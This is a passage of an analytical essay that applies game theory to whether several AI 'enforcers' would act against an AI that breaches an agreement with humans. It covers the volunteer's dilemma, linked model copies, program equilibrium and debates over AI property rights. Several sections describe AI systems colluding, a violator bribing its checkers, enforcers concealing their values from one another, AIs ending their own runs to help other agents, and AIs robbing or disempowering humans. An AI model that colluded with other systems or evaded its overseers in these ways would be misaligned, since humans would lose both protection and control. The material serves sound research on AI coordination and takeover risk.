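Real enforcers would differ in how much they would lose by acting, and each might be the only one to know its own loss. The economists Christopher Bliss and Barry Nalebuff analysed this case in 1984. In Bliss and Nalebuff's model, as summarised in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994), everyone values the public good equally, and those who would lose more by acting wait longer. The member who would lose least therefore acts first. *Preemption Contests Between Groups* (Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg, 2019) points out that delay can coordinate the group in this way.

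Adding an enforcer to such a group makes everyone already in it more reluctant to act, since there is one more party to wait for, but the newcomer might have a very low cost. If costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 5 and 35, for example, the lowest cost averages 15 among two enforcers and about 7.7 among ten. Battaglini and Palfrey prove that in their version this gain outweighs the added reluctance, so a larger group is more likely to succeed and nobody in it is worse off.

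In Li's restatement of Bliss and Nalebuff's result for very large groups, the share of the benefit lost to delay approaches the lowest possible cost divided by the benefit. With costs between 5 and 35 and a benefit of 100, a very large group would lose about 5% of the benefit. If the lowest possible cost were close to zero, the loss would almost disappear. If every enforcer had a cost of exactly 20, the loss would be 20% in any group of two or more.

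Bergstrom (2017), in *The Good Samaritan and Traffic on the Road to Jericho*, finds the same contrast when travellers come across someone in trouble one after another. If the travellers are all alike, then beyond a certain level of traffic, a busier road does not shorten the expected wait for help. If stopping is a greater burden for some than for others, help comes sooner on a busier road, even though each traveller is less likely to stop.

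These results seriously weaken the claim that more enforcers make the petitioner less safe. But they depend on enforcers differing in how burdensome they find it to act, and ten copies of one model might hardly differ. They also don't fully apply when all the enforcers choose once, at the same time. For that case, Battaglini and Palfrey's *Welfare in the Volunteer's Dilemma* shows that members of a larger group are better off on average, but that the chance of success can fall as well as rise with group size. The enforcers' higher average welfare doesn't help the petitioner, who needs them to succeed.

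### Large groups and the cost of punishing bystanders

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson made the best-known argument against relying on large groups. *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017) quotes his conclusion that a larger group falls further short of the best supply of a collective good and is less likely to obtain even a minimal amount. One member of a large group makes little difference to the result and may receive only a small share of the benefit.

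When enforcers have to divide the benefit, each one's share shrinks as their number grows. Suppose ending the breach costs an enforcer 20 and restores trade worth 1,000 in total. Ten enforcers would get 100 each, so any of them would gain by ending it alone. A hundred would get 10 each, so none would act, even if it were certain nobody else would. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain by providing the good alone. Failure can be certain in a group that isn't privileged, but the volunteer's dilemma assumes a privileged one, which is why its failure rate levels off.

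Olson's remedy was selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether an individual contributed. The case for the alarm relied on one, the loss that an enforcer suffers for staying out of a successful sanction. But the others may have to give something up to impose that loss. If they stop trading with a bystander, they lose the trade too, so each would prefer that the rest do the shunning. This is called the second-order free-rider problem, and punishing those who fail to shun would only raise it again. Diekmann (1993) makes a related point about the original offence in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, using the example of a price cartel in which one firm undercuts the others. The other firms all want somebody to discipline it, but each would rather another firm did so.

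The problem gets worse as more enforcers stand aside. Suppose an enforcer loses 3 points for each bystander it shuns. If nine of the ten answered the alarm, each of them has one bystander to shun and loses 3 points. If only one answered, it has nine to shun and loses 27, on top of the 20 it has already lost. Penalties could therefore sustain an existing habit of answering alarms, but they would be much less useful for starting one.

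Some penalties require no sacrifice from the enforcer. An enforcer that refuses to rescue a former bystander, for example, avoids the burden of a rescue. But the other enforcers must be able to tell a justified refusal from shirking, or they will stop helping the one that refused. The buyers in Hadfield and Weingast's model avoid an endless chain of punishments for failing to punish in a harsher way. Once one buyer sits out a boycott, all joint punishment ends.

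### Strategic waiting and felt responsibility

Campos-Mercade lists three common psychological explanations for why people in groups are reluctant to act, none of which involves free riding. People may fear looking foolish if they have misread the situation, or they may take others' inaction as a sign that nothing is wrong. The third explanation is diffusion of responsibility, a term that some economists and sociologists also use for strategic waiting.

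The two accounts make different predictions about when people help. Someone who feels less responsible in a crowd feels less bad about not helping, and so is less likely to help, but has no particular reason to delay. Someone who hopes another person will help instead does have a reason to wait a while. Campos-Mercade designed a laboratory experiment to test this difference. Subjects waited longer when more of them could help, although the person in need got help sooner.

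They also call for different remedies. Telling a bystander "this is up to you" may restore a weakened sense of duty, but the same message changes a calculating enforcer's choice only if it changes what that enforcer expects the others to do.

Still, the two can work together. Suppose an enforcer has a sense of duty, or a trained disposition with the same effect, that makes it count its own failure to act as a loss of 10. The net cost of acting is then 10, and the chance that all ten enforcers abstain drops from 17% to about 8%. If the duty is spread over the group, so that each enforcer counts its inaction as a loss of only 1, the chance is about 16%. In an AI system, this would depend on training, and a developer could in principle build an enforcer whose sense of duty did not shrink with the number of others present. If that enforcer counted inaction as a loss of more than 20, it would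 always act.

### Why one enforcer might step forward

Even among purely self-interested enforcers, a known difference in stakes can determine who acts. Bilodeau and Slivinski assume that everyone knows everyone else's costs and benefits, and that the need for the job eventually ends. Suppose a breach will last 50 days unless someone stops it, and enforcers A and B each lose 2 a day while it lasts. Stopping it would cost A 20 and B 30. After day 35, B has less than 30 left to lose, so B will never act. A would still gain by acting until day 40, and since B won't act, A does so as soon as day 35 arrives. Just before then, B would rather endure the last few hours of harm than act, so A has no reason to wait for B at that point either. The same reasoning works backwards to the first day, so A acts immediately and B never does. In a larger group, other things equal, the volunteer is the enforcer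 with the highest ratio of benefit to cost.

In theory, a difference between losing 20 and losing 21 by acting would be enough to settle who acts. That is hard to believe in practice, because the argument fails if one player suspects that the other has misjudged its losses. Large and obvious differences are more promising. In his 1993 paper, Diekmann considers two players who would each gain 100 if either acted, a strong one who would lose 10 by acting and a weak one who would lose 50. If both choose at random in equilibrium, the strong player abstains half the time and the weak one only 10% of the time. He compares this to expecting the non-swimmers to jump in after a drowning person while the only swimmer stays on the bank. Players seem more likely to treat strength as a focal point for who should act, and only 5% of the students he put in the strong position abstained.

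Enforcers may want to hide how much they have at stake. Li finds that when the other players believe one player values the good highly, they wait for that player to act, so that player ends up providing the good sooner. An AI system that cared about humans would therefore have a reason to hide this from other AI systems, which is a problem for a petitioner hoping that sympathetic systems will come forward.

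Repeated dealings allow enforcers to take turns. Over ten breaches, an enforcer that acts once and benefits every time earns 980, compared with an expected 800 if all of them choose at random each time. The enforcer whose turn it is has a good reason to act because it expects the others not to. It might skip its turn if it thought another would cover for it. The others would then have to weigh the damage of leaving the breach unpunished against the damage of teaching it that skipping works. If serious breaches are rare, or the first one could end the agreement, the enforcers have little future cooperation to protect.

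A good reputation may also be a reason to act. In the experiment by Bergstrom and colleagues, one member of each group had missed out on a $10 bonus, and any of the others could pay to help. Some subjects volunteered at the first possible instant, which suggests that they wanted to be the one who helped. When helping cost $1, 22% of subjects did this if volunteers stayed anonymous and 36% did if the experimenters announced who had paid. When it cost $4, the figures were 15% and 19%. If each of ten enforcers independently had a 15% chance of volunteering immediately, there would be an 80% chance that at least one would. Nobody knows the corresponding rate for AI systems.

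Reputation matters to a self-interested enforcer if other parties reward it, perhaps by preferring to trade with a system that has protected humans before. Once that reputation is worth more than 20, each enforcer would rather act first than wait for another. Competition between groups can also speed up action. In the model of Barbieri and colleagues, the first group with a member who acts wins a benefit for all its members, and more rivalry between groups shortens the delay. Two alliances of AI systems might race to stop a violator if the winner could keep its computers. But a reward for being first also gives enforcers a reason to act on an alarm before checking it.

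All of these replies give enforcers a way to tell who should act without discussing it. Enforcers that can talk to each other may not need one. Diekmann concluded in 1985 that the question of what a rational player should do has a definitive answer only when the players can communicate freely.

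## The case that AI systems would settle the response among themselves

Enforcers that can talk to one another could agree on who will act. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, goes further and argues that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent, even if its members want different things. If so, the enforcers would not wait for one another after an alarm, or need an alarm to coordinate. They would decide together whether the breach deserved a response. Yudkowsky expects this to go badly for the petitioner, because he thinks twenty superintelligences (AI systems far more capable than people) would cooperate with one another but not with humanity.

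### Copies that choose alike

In the simplest case, the ten enforcers are copies of the same model and receive the same alarm. The same process makes all ten decisions, so each copy can treat its own conclusion as very strong evidence of what the other nine will conclude, even though no copy influences another. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, compares this kind of link to a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who both divide 507 by 13 and get the same answer because arithmetic is the same in both places.

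Hofstadter calls people superrational if they take this likeness into account and ask which choice would be best if everybody made it. In his Platonia dilemma, a trillionaire offers $1 billion to twenty people who cannot confer. Anyone can claim the money by telegram, but if more than one telegram arrives, nobody gets it. Nobody wins if all twenty send a telegram or if none does, so Hofstadter's solution is for each person to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one chosen number. Exactly one telegram then arrives about 38% of the time.

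Ten copies can treat the volunteer's dilemma the same way, by looking for the acting probability that serves each of them best if all ten use it. In the notation used for independent enforcers, where x is the probability that one of them abstains, each copy's expected payoff is

b(1 − x^N) − c(1 − x)

The first part is the benefit times the chance that somebody acts. The second is the cost times the chance that this particular copy acts. The payoff is highest when

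x^(N−1) = c/(Nb)

so the probability that nobody acts is

x^N = (c/(Nb))^(N/(N−1))

With a benefit of 100 and a cost of 20, each of ten linked copies acts about 35% of the time, and the chance that nobody acts is about 1.3%, compared with 17% for ten independent enforcers. The formula for linked copies is the same as the one for independent enforcers, except that c/(Nb) replaces c/b. Each copy in effect counts the benefit to all ten, so linked copies behave as independent enforcers would if a remedy were worth 1,000 to each of them instead of 100.

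| Number of enforcers | Nobody acts, independent enforcers | Nobody acts, linked copies |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 13% | 1.8% |
| 10 | 17% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 19.7% | 0.2% |

Beyond four copies, adding more makes failure less likely, which is the reverse of what happens with independent enforcers.

If one copy accepts an argument for ignoring a random draw that assigns it to act, the other copies will accept it too, and nobody will act. One such argument is that there is only a 2% chance that the other nine have all abstained, so acting appears to gain the copy 2 and lose it 20. Hofstadter considers the same temptation in the Platonia dilemma and replies that someone who would ignore the die never really decided to follow it.

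The copies still waste some effort, because on average 3.5 of them act where one would do. Giving every copy a serial number and a rule that number one acts would fix this and remove the waiting problem, raising the average payoff from about 92 to 98. The numbers have to come from outside, since exact copies with identical inputs cannot break a tie by reasoning. The rule also needs a backup in case number one is offline. If number two takes over after a minute and each is offline 5% of the time, the chance that neither is available is 0.25%, as long as their outages are unrelated.

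Hofstadter tested his reasoning on twenty friends with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. Each friend would have received $57 if all had cooperated and $19 if all had defected. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, one of them after flipping a coin. This result counts against expecting linked choices from reasoners who are merely alike, which may include AI systems from different companies. It is weaker evidence about copies of one system because copies, unlike friends, run the same process.

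### When ten copies make one mistake

When enforcers' choices are linked, their errors are linked too. Suppose a violator robs people through thousands of small contracts, and nothing in the training of ten enforcers prepared them to recognise this as a breach. If the enforcers are copies of one another, all ten may dismiss the alarm for the same reason.

If a model overlooked 5% of real breaches even after an alarm, ten copies of it would all overlook the same 5%, raising their total failure rate from 1.3% to about 6%. Ten unrelated enforcers that each overlooked 5% would almost never all overlook the same breach. If the model overlooked more than about 16% of breaches, the petitioner would be safer with ten unrelated enforcers, even though they leave the work to one another 17% of the time.

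Sending the same alarm to more copies would not help. The petitioner would have to change the alarm, perhaps by presenting the evidence differently, or reach a system with different training. The petitioner could test an alarm on one copy first, but that copy might respond differently if it recognised the test.

The danger is greatest when the violator runs on the same model as the enforcers. The reasoning that led it to break the agreement could also lead them to excuse the breach or commit their own. Copies in different circumstances might still act differently, since a copy that runs a power grid has opportunities that a copy in a hospital lacks.

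### Programs that read one another

AI systems from different developers might reach a similar result by reading each other's code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 under the name program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that takes the other players' programs as input and picks an action. The programs are in equilibrium if no player would gain by switching programs while the others kept theirs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) traces the earliest cooperative programs of this kind to McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988).

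Suppose two enforcers can each undo half of a breach. An enforcer loses 20 by undoing its half, and each enforcer gains 15 from it. If both act, each gains 10 overall. If only one acts, it loses 5 overall and the other gains 15. Each does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma and neither acts.

Now suppose each enforcer submits a program that acts if the other's program is identical to its own and otherwise waits. This program, known as CliqueBot, is the first example in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). Two CliqueBots both act, and each enforcer gets 10. An enforcer that submitted anything else would face a partner that waits, and could get no more than 0. Acting together is therefore now an equilibrium, although the payoffs have not changed.

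CliqueBot is brittle because a stray comma in one program can end cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues describe a more flexible program, DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). It cooperates only if it finds a mathematical proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. No other program can exploit it as long as the proof system proves only true statements.

Andrew Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two DupocBots cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though each can cooperate only after proving that the other will. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. If a formal system can prove that a statement is true provided it is provable, then the system can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is that both programs cooperate. If it has a short enough proof, both programs will find that proof and cooperate, which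 makes the statement true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then guarantees that the proof exists.

Programs could also settle a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose ten enforcers are numbered 0 to 9 and each submits a program. If all ten submit the same one, the enforcer whose number matches a public random digit acts. If any program differs, the other enforcers each act independently with a 16% probability. An enforcer that submits the common program expects a payoff of 98, and one that submits something else expects at most 80. The program carries out the choice once the digit appears, so the chosen enforcer cannot hesitate.

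Some designs that work for two players can fail in larger groups. One kind of program simulates its opponent and responds to what the simulation does. To stop the simulations from going on forever, it skips this step with a small probability ε and cooperates. With three players, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average (*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, 2024), so the number tends to grow without limit unless ε is at least a half. With ten enforcers, ε would have to be at least eight ninths, so the programs would rarely check one another. A shared list of random numbers that made every simulation stop at the same depth would avoid this.

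A bigger difficulty is that today's AI systems are neural networks, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Rival companies also have reasons to keep those numbers secret. But cooperation may not require full access. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) examines agents that observe only how similar they are to each other. Duclaux and colleagues gave each program a belief about its opponent, based, for example, on knowing that both come from the same family of models. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium and also produced more cooperation in a simulated population where the more successful programs spread.

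Duclaux and colleagues present this as a warning about AI systems that are supposed to check one another and instead collude. They cite reports from 2026 of AI agents that ended their own runs to get information for others. Enforcers that could trust each other enough to stop a violator might also be able to trust the violator.

### Inspecting minds and building a successor

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggest several ways AI systems could come to trust each other. They might inspect each other's minds for dishonesty. If their minds were too hard to read, they might redesign themselves to be easier to check. Or they might jointly supervise the construction of a new AI that each trusted to represent its interests. If ten enforcers handed their powers to such an AI, there would be only one enforcer, and no question of who should go first.

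Leskelä finds serious weaknesses in all of these. AI systems produced by large-scale training may be as opaque as brains. Humans share an evolutionary history that adapted them to reading one another, which separately trained AI systems lack, so these systems could be worse than people at judging honesty. A system could also hide something in its surroundings before making itself transparent.

If the enforcers jointly built an arbitrator to examine them and report whether their promises were sincere, it would probably have to be far more capable than any of them. Leskelä points out that researchers, who each have many billions of neurons, still mostly fail to understand a worm with 302. The enforcers would also have to gain enough from credible promises to justify building the arbitrator.

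Leskelä thinks trust is more likely to be patchy. One system may trust a second because they share components, and the second may trust a third because they have worked together. The first and third can then make a deal through the second. With a few such links, a group of enforcers could assign a responder without being anything like a single agent. But a system outside the network might learn of the plan too late or refuse to believe it.

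Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, rejects the assumption that coordination fails mainly because people are irrational. Fully rational parties can still fail to reach a bargain if they have private information or cannot bind their future selves. Both problems could easily affect enforcers. One that would lose 20 by acting may say it would lose 60, hoping another will act instead. An honest enforcer could prove its claim by opening itself to inspection, but that might expose its weaknesses to rivals. An enforcer that promised to take the next turn might also break its promise if it no longer needed the others' goodwill by then.

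Assadi is also cautious about what he calls "treaty bots", AI systems that the parties to an agreement build together to enforce it. One party might hide a back door in the design that a less sophisticated party might be unable to find. He expects AI systems to coordinate better than humans do, but not perfectly. The evidence seems to support no more than that. The results about programs are proofs, but they assume a degree of openness that present AI systems lack, and nobody has shown that more advanced ones will have it.

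Enforcers could hardly design and check a joint successor while a violator was seizing power stations. If they had built one years earlier, it would be ready to respond, but the petitioner would depend on a single system's view of whether humans deserved help.

### Whether the settlement would include humans

Yudkowsky and Soares explain how AI systems could respect one another's property but not humans'. They imagine two AIs agreeing that neither will touch the other's belongings without negotiating first. The deal does not require them to recognise human ownership of most of the Earth if humans could not put up much of a fight. An AI could also rob humans without getting a reputation as a thief, just as people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen do not conclude that he will steal from his neighbours.

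The methods that might let AI systems trust one another would also exclude humans. Humans could not inspect a superintelligent mind, and if the AI systems proposed a joint successor, humans could not tell whether its design was honest or would cheat them. *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, a post by Soares, discusses AI systems that follow logical decision theory. This theory tells an agent to choose as if it were setting the result of its reasoning wherever that same reasoning occurs, much as Hofstadter's superrational players do. Soares argues that such agents are not friendly by nature, but cooperate when another party's choice depends on theirs. A human who cannot tell an AI that will keep a bargain from one that won't must treat both the same way, so the honest AI gains nothing by being honest.

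The violator might even be able to bribe the enforcers after an alarm. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky describes a similar deal between an AI that designs a machine and another that checks the design for the humans. The designer can offer the checker half of everything they could take together. Suppose a remedy is worth 30 to each of ten enforcers and one of them must give up 20 to carry it out, so that they gain 280 altogether. If the breach is worth 1,000 to the violator, it can offer them 50 each and keep 500. Both sides then do better than they would after a remedy, and neither has to count the humans' losses. The offer works only if the enforcers believe the violator, so the transparency that helps them coordinate would also help the violator.

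Enforcers could also stop the violator and keep what it had taken. They might have good reason to prevent a rival from gaining a city's power stations, whoever owned them, but that would not give them a reason to return the stations to their owners.

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* describes how AI systems might gradually organise, starting with strikes, then pooling money for research, and eventually funding police forces to protect ordinary AI systems from rogue humans and rogue AI systems. Such a police force would settle who responds, but only when the victim is an AI system. Goldstein also thinks that humans and AI systems may lack focal points for limiting violence. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities and prisoners because both sides have them, while AI systems may have neither. AI enforcers might likewise find it easier to agree on a rule against destroying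 computers than on one against harming people.

### The fear of being next

Assadi thinks that robbing humans would frighten other owners. He proposes giving AI systems property rights, so that they hold wealth under the same law as humans and have something to lose if that law breaks down. He asks why the other 49 American states don't seize Alaska's roughly $1 trillion in wealth, since they could change the law and would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back mainly because a seizure would make every other owner wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. He expects AI systems to reason the same way about robbing humans, even if humans no longer do any useful work.

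This fear could account for the benefit of 100 in the ten-enforcer example. Suppose an enforcer owns property worth 10,000 to it, and an unpunished theft from humans raises its chance of losing all of it by one percentage point. Undoing the theft is then worth 100 to the enforcer. If it sees humans as a separate case, like the farmer's hen, the theft might raise that chance by only a tenth of a point. Undoing the theft would then be worth 10, less than the 20 the enforcer would lose by acting.

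In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, a podcast interview from February 2026, the host Daniel Filan argues that AI systems could adopt an obvious rule of protecting everyone who still does useful work and no one else. Assadi replies that AI systems will become obsolete too, as better ones replace them. A system that expects to live off its savings one day has good reason to oppose a rule that allows others to rob those who no longer do useful work.

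Filan then supposes that the best AI systems, which do 60% of the work, never expect to become obsolete. Assadi answers that weaker systems do the remaining 40% and might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans robbed. Filan objects that the strongest systems could seize the weaker ones' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi replies that the weaker systems could destroy their computers first, and that an economy may always need small, cheap models for simple work. They leave open how hard it will be to break a valuable computer, which matters a great deal because a threat to strike protects nobody if the strongest systems can replace the strikers.

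Filan also points out that humans kill pigs without worrying that more powerful beings will copy the example. Assadi replies that pigs never belonged to a system of mutual restraint, and that few people have ever expected more powerful beings to arrive, while AI systems will know that better ones are coming. He instead compares humans to an ice-cream seller on a beach, who may not understand how Amazon works, but Amazon does not rob him. This comparison is less reassuring because the seller lives under a government that Amazon cannot overpower.

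Assadi also discusses the removal of the Cherokee from their land under President Andrew Jackson, after settlers had invaded it. He considers this a mistake, because it gave tribes further west good reason to distrust the United States and made later wars worse. But the people who learned to fear the government were those in a similar position to the Cherokee. White landowners, whose government would have had to stop the settlers, had much less reason to think they would be next. Assadi's argument would protect humans only if powerful AI systems saw their own position as more like that of the western tribes than that of the landowners.

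Filan also raises the possibility of a chain reaction. Perhaps each AI has a 0.5% chance of robbing humans, and once one has done it, the others have less reason to hold back. With a hundred independent systems, there would be a 39% chance that at least one starts. Assadi agrees that this is worrying and suggests that AI systems might police each other to protect the property system. But policing would benefit every owner, including those that left it to others, so the enforcers would face the volunteer's dilemma again unless they could coordinate.

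This is a problem for a petitioner who hopes that AI systems will both coordinate well and fear for their own property. Assadi says that property rights exist to solve coordination problems, and that AI systems without such problems would have no reason to keep them. A perfectly coordinated group could rob humans and guarantee that none of its members would be next. He makes a similar exception for a single AI that quickly outgrows the rest of the economy. Partly for this reason, he still puts the risk of an outcome such as human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% with AI property rights, and perhaps twice that without them. These are guesses, but even Assadi, the optimist in this dispute, does not think the fear of being next is guaranteed to protect humans.

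Other motives have different weaknesses. Salib and Goldstein rely more on gains from trade with humans, and one of them has conceded in an online discussion that such trade could stop being worthwhile. Concern for humans from training would not depend on trade or fear. In the AXRP interview, Assadi says Anthropic's Claude already shows a kind of love for humans, and Filan replies that this is little evidence about other companies' models.

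If the enforcers do care about humans, even slightly, coordination becomes very useful to the petitioner. Suppose an enforcer that acts loses 20, and each of ten enforcers values a remedy at only 3 because of its concern for humans. None would act alone. But together they gain 30 from a remedy, so they could choose one to act and split that loss, leaving each with a net gain of 1. Coordination can therefore turn a weak concern for humans into effective protection, but it cannot create that concern, so enforcers that valued a remedy at 0 would still not act.

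### What an alarm could still change

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, an alarm would achieve almost nothing. The enforcers would have no stake in the breach, and they would probably have noticed it before any human did. Humans would have to protect themselves earlier, by making AI systems that care about them or by not building such powerful systems. An alarm would matter only if it revealed a threat to the AI systems themselves.

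A well-coordinated group that did care about humans would not need an alarm to choose a responder, but it might need one for information. Humans may know things the enforcers don't, such as whether the humans really consented to a transfer of land. The enforcers' programs could also use the alarm as a trigger, so that a valid petition automatically made the chosen enforcer act.

Under Assadi's argument, an alarm could raise the value of a remedy as well as an enforcer's confidence that others will act. A theft gives other owners reason to fear for their own property only if they hear about it, and a public theft that goes unpunished shows everyone that the rules have stopped working. If a quiet theft raised each enforcer's chance of losing everything by 0.1 percentage points and a public one raised it by 1 percentage point, publicity would increase the value of a remedy from 10 to 100. Enforcers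 that coordinate imperfectly would also still need to know who should respond, so the alarm would remain useful as a focal point.

The petitioner might then do best to appeal to the weaker AI systems, which expect to become obsolete and have the most to fear from a rule that lets the strong rob the useless. These systems are the least able to stop a powerful violator by themselves, but they may be able to make the stronger systems act if they can withhold work that those systems need.

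## Whether one enforcer is enough or several are needed

The number of enforcers needed to end a breach depends on the violator. If the violator runs on rented computers, one enforcer may be able to cut it off. If it has its own power stations and copies of itself in several countries, stopping it may take three enforcers, or six. The arguments for and against the alarm may both be right, because they assume different situations. The argument for it assumes that several enforcers must act and that an enforcer loses something by standing aside. The argument against it mostly assumes that one enforcer could do the whole job and that everyone would share the benefit.

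As an enforcer grows more confident that others will act, its best response depends on the game. The table shows one enforcer's expected gain from acting instead of waiting, in a group of ten where each of the other nine acts independently with the same probability. Acting lowers an enforcer's payoff by 20, and a remedy raises it by 100. In the middle row, a sanction succeeds if at least six of the others join, and an enforcer that stays out of a successful sanction gets 50 instead of 100.

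| Chance that each of the others acts | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One is enough (volunteer's dilemma) | +80 | −7 | −19 | −20 | −20 |
| Several must act, and those who stay out lose (assurance game) | −20 | −20 | −15 | +4 | +26 |
| Three must act, and everyone benefits (threshold public good) | −20 | +10 | −4 | −18 | −20 |

An enforcer that is confident the others will act is less likely to act itself in the volunteer's dilemma and more likely to in the assurance game. In the threshold public goods game, confidence can have either effect. An enforcer's effort would be wasted if it got no help and would add nothing if it got plenty, so acting is worthwhile only when it expects a moderate amount of help.

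### Three enforcers out of ten

Suppose a breach ends if at least three of the ten enforcers act, and all ten then gain 100. One enforcer's act changes the result only if exactly two of the other nine act. With fewer than two, the breach stands anyway, and with more than two, it ends anyway. There are 36 ways to pick two enforcers from nine, so if each acts with probability p, the chance of exactly two is 36p²(1 − p)^7. An enforcer does equally well by acting or waiting when that chance equals the cost of acting divided by the benefit:

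36p²(1 − p)^7 = 0.2

Two values of p solve this, about 0.114 and 0.365. There is also an equilibrium at p = 0, because an enforcer that acts alone loses 20 and achieves nothing.

| Chance that each enforcer acts | Average number of responders | Chance that the breach ends | Expected payoff for each enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 0.114 | 1.1 | 10% | 7 |
| 0.365 | 3.6 | 77% | 70 |

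The middle equilibrium is a tipping point. If enforcers think the others are slightly more than 11.4% likely to act, each does better by acting, so the probability rises to 36.5%. If they think the others are slightly less likely than that to act, each does better by not acting, and the probability falls to zero. *Shared rewarding overcomes defection traps in generalized volunteer's dilemmas* (2013) describes the same pattern and calls the state with no volunteers a defection trap. It also finds that a larger group lowers the other two equilibria. With twenty enforcers and three still required, they fall to about 5.6% and 17.4%, and the chance of success at the higher one falls to 70%.

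An alarm could free the enforcers from the trap by assuring each of them that the others know of the breach. If that raises expectations past the tipping point, the petitioner's chance of a remedy rises from zero to 77%.

But publicity alone can't raise the chance further. If each enforcer thought each of the others was 50% likely to act, it would see only a 7% chance that exactly two of them would, so it would wait. A failure rate of 23% therefore remains however loud the alarm is, and in nearly all of those failures one or two enforcers act and lose 20 for nothing. Publicity also can't help much if acting is too costly. The chance that exactly two of nine enforcers act is at most about 31% for any p, so if acting cost more than 31, the only equilibrium in which all ten behave alike would be for all of them to wait.

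The enforcers do much better if they don't all behave alike. Suppose three of them are certain to act and the other seven are certain to wait. Each of the three knows that the breach will continue if it doesn't act, so each prefers to act at any cost below 100, and the breach always ends. But there are 120 ways to choose three enforcers from ten, and enforcers that cannot confer can't tell which three to expect. An alarm that names three enforcers selects one of those 120 groups.

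### One loudspeaker, opposite effects

Kyle Thomas, Steven Pinker and other psychologists have used a loudspeaker announcement in both an assurance game and a volunteer's dilemma. In the assurance game, described in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, players took the roles of a butcher and a baker. Each could work alone for a small, certain profit or try to make hot dogs and buns with the other, which could pay more but only if both chose it.

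The researchers varied how players learned what they would earn by working together. According to Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge*, about 15% tried working together when a player knew the terms but not whether the partner did. This rose to about 50% when the partners had shared knowledge, and to 85% after a loudspeaker announcement. The 15% rate barely changed when the researchers altered the payoffs or the number of people. The four experiments included 1,033 people in total, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

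This is strong evidence that the alarm works in an assurance game. But neither the butcher nor the baker could benefit from the other's effort without joining in, so the result provides little evidence about enforcers that would benefit from a remedy even if they didn't help.

Thomas and colleagues studied that situation in *Recursive mentalizing and common knowledge in the bystander effect* (2016). Jarrett (2016) explains in *The Bystander Effect is about more than the diffusion of responsibility* that more than 2,000 people, in groups of two or five, played merchants in an imaginary market for real money. Each merchant earned $1 a day. Sometimes the market's manager needed one merchant to help, and whoever helped lost half of that day's earnings. If nobody helped, every merchant lost the whole dollar.

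These payoffs create a volunteer's dilemma in which helping costs half of what a rescue is worth. In the symmetric equilibrium, each merchant would help 50% of the time in a pair and 16% of the time in a group of five. When a loudspeaker announced the manager's need, people were less likely to help in the larger group. When a messenger told them privately, group size made little or no difference, according to Pinker's account in Behavioral Scientist. People also helped more often after a private message than after the announcement, the reverse of what happened with the butcher and the baker.

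Some messengers also told a merchant what the other merchants knew, and willingness to help alternately rose and fell with each added level of knowledge. Two enforcers, A and B, illustrate why. If A hears of a breach and has no sign that B knows, A should act. If A learns that B knows but thinks A doesn't, A can expect B to act and should wait. Suppose instead that B knows that A knows, but wrongly believes that A thinks only A knows. B will leave the job to A, so A should act if it realises this. One more level reverses the answer again. The merchants followed this pattern through four levels, and their rate of helping after the loudspeaker announcement was between the highs and the lows.

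A sense of duty that simply faded would not produce this zigzag. The researchers conclude that people hold back in groups at least partly because they work out what others will do. AI enforcers could certainly reason the same way.

Jarrett quotes the researchers' advice that people who ask for help by email can use the "cc" and "bcc" fields to control who knows what. A petitioner could write privately to all ten enforcers and let each believe it was the only one contacted. If one enforcer were enough, all ten would act, and together they would end up 180 worse off than if one had acted. They would then talk to each other and learn what had happened, and the next time one of them received a private letter, it would no longer believe that nobody else knew. An honest private letter to a single enforcer avoids this waste, but if that enforcer ignores it, no other enforcer knows about the request.

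### Publicity when a group must reach a threshold

Deutchman (2023), in *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, reports experiments on a threshold public good. Each of six players had 30 cents and could put all or none of it into a common pot. If enough players contributed, the experimenters doubled the pot and divided it equally among all six, including those who had kept their money. If too few did, the contributors lost their money. Some players learned that everyone had seen the same instructions and knew that the others had, while other players learned that only they knew the threshold for certain.

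In the first experiment, with 2,252 people, these shares paid in:

| Contributors required | Common knowledge of the threshold | Private knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 78% | 70% |
| 4 of 6 | 72% | 72% |
| 6 of 6 | 78% | 65% |

Overall, 76% contributed with common knowledge and 69% with private knowledge. In a second experiment with 1,859 people, the figures were 80% and 74%. This time common knowledge also helped when the threshold was four, which suggests that the lack of an effect there in the first experiment may have been due to chance.

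The players' predictions fit the theory behind the alarm. Those with common knowledge expected more of the others to pay in and were more confident in that prediction. Deutchman found that these expectations could account statistically for the whole difference. But the difference was only six or seven percentage points, compared with about seventy for the butcher and the baker.

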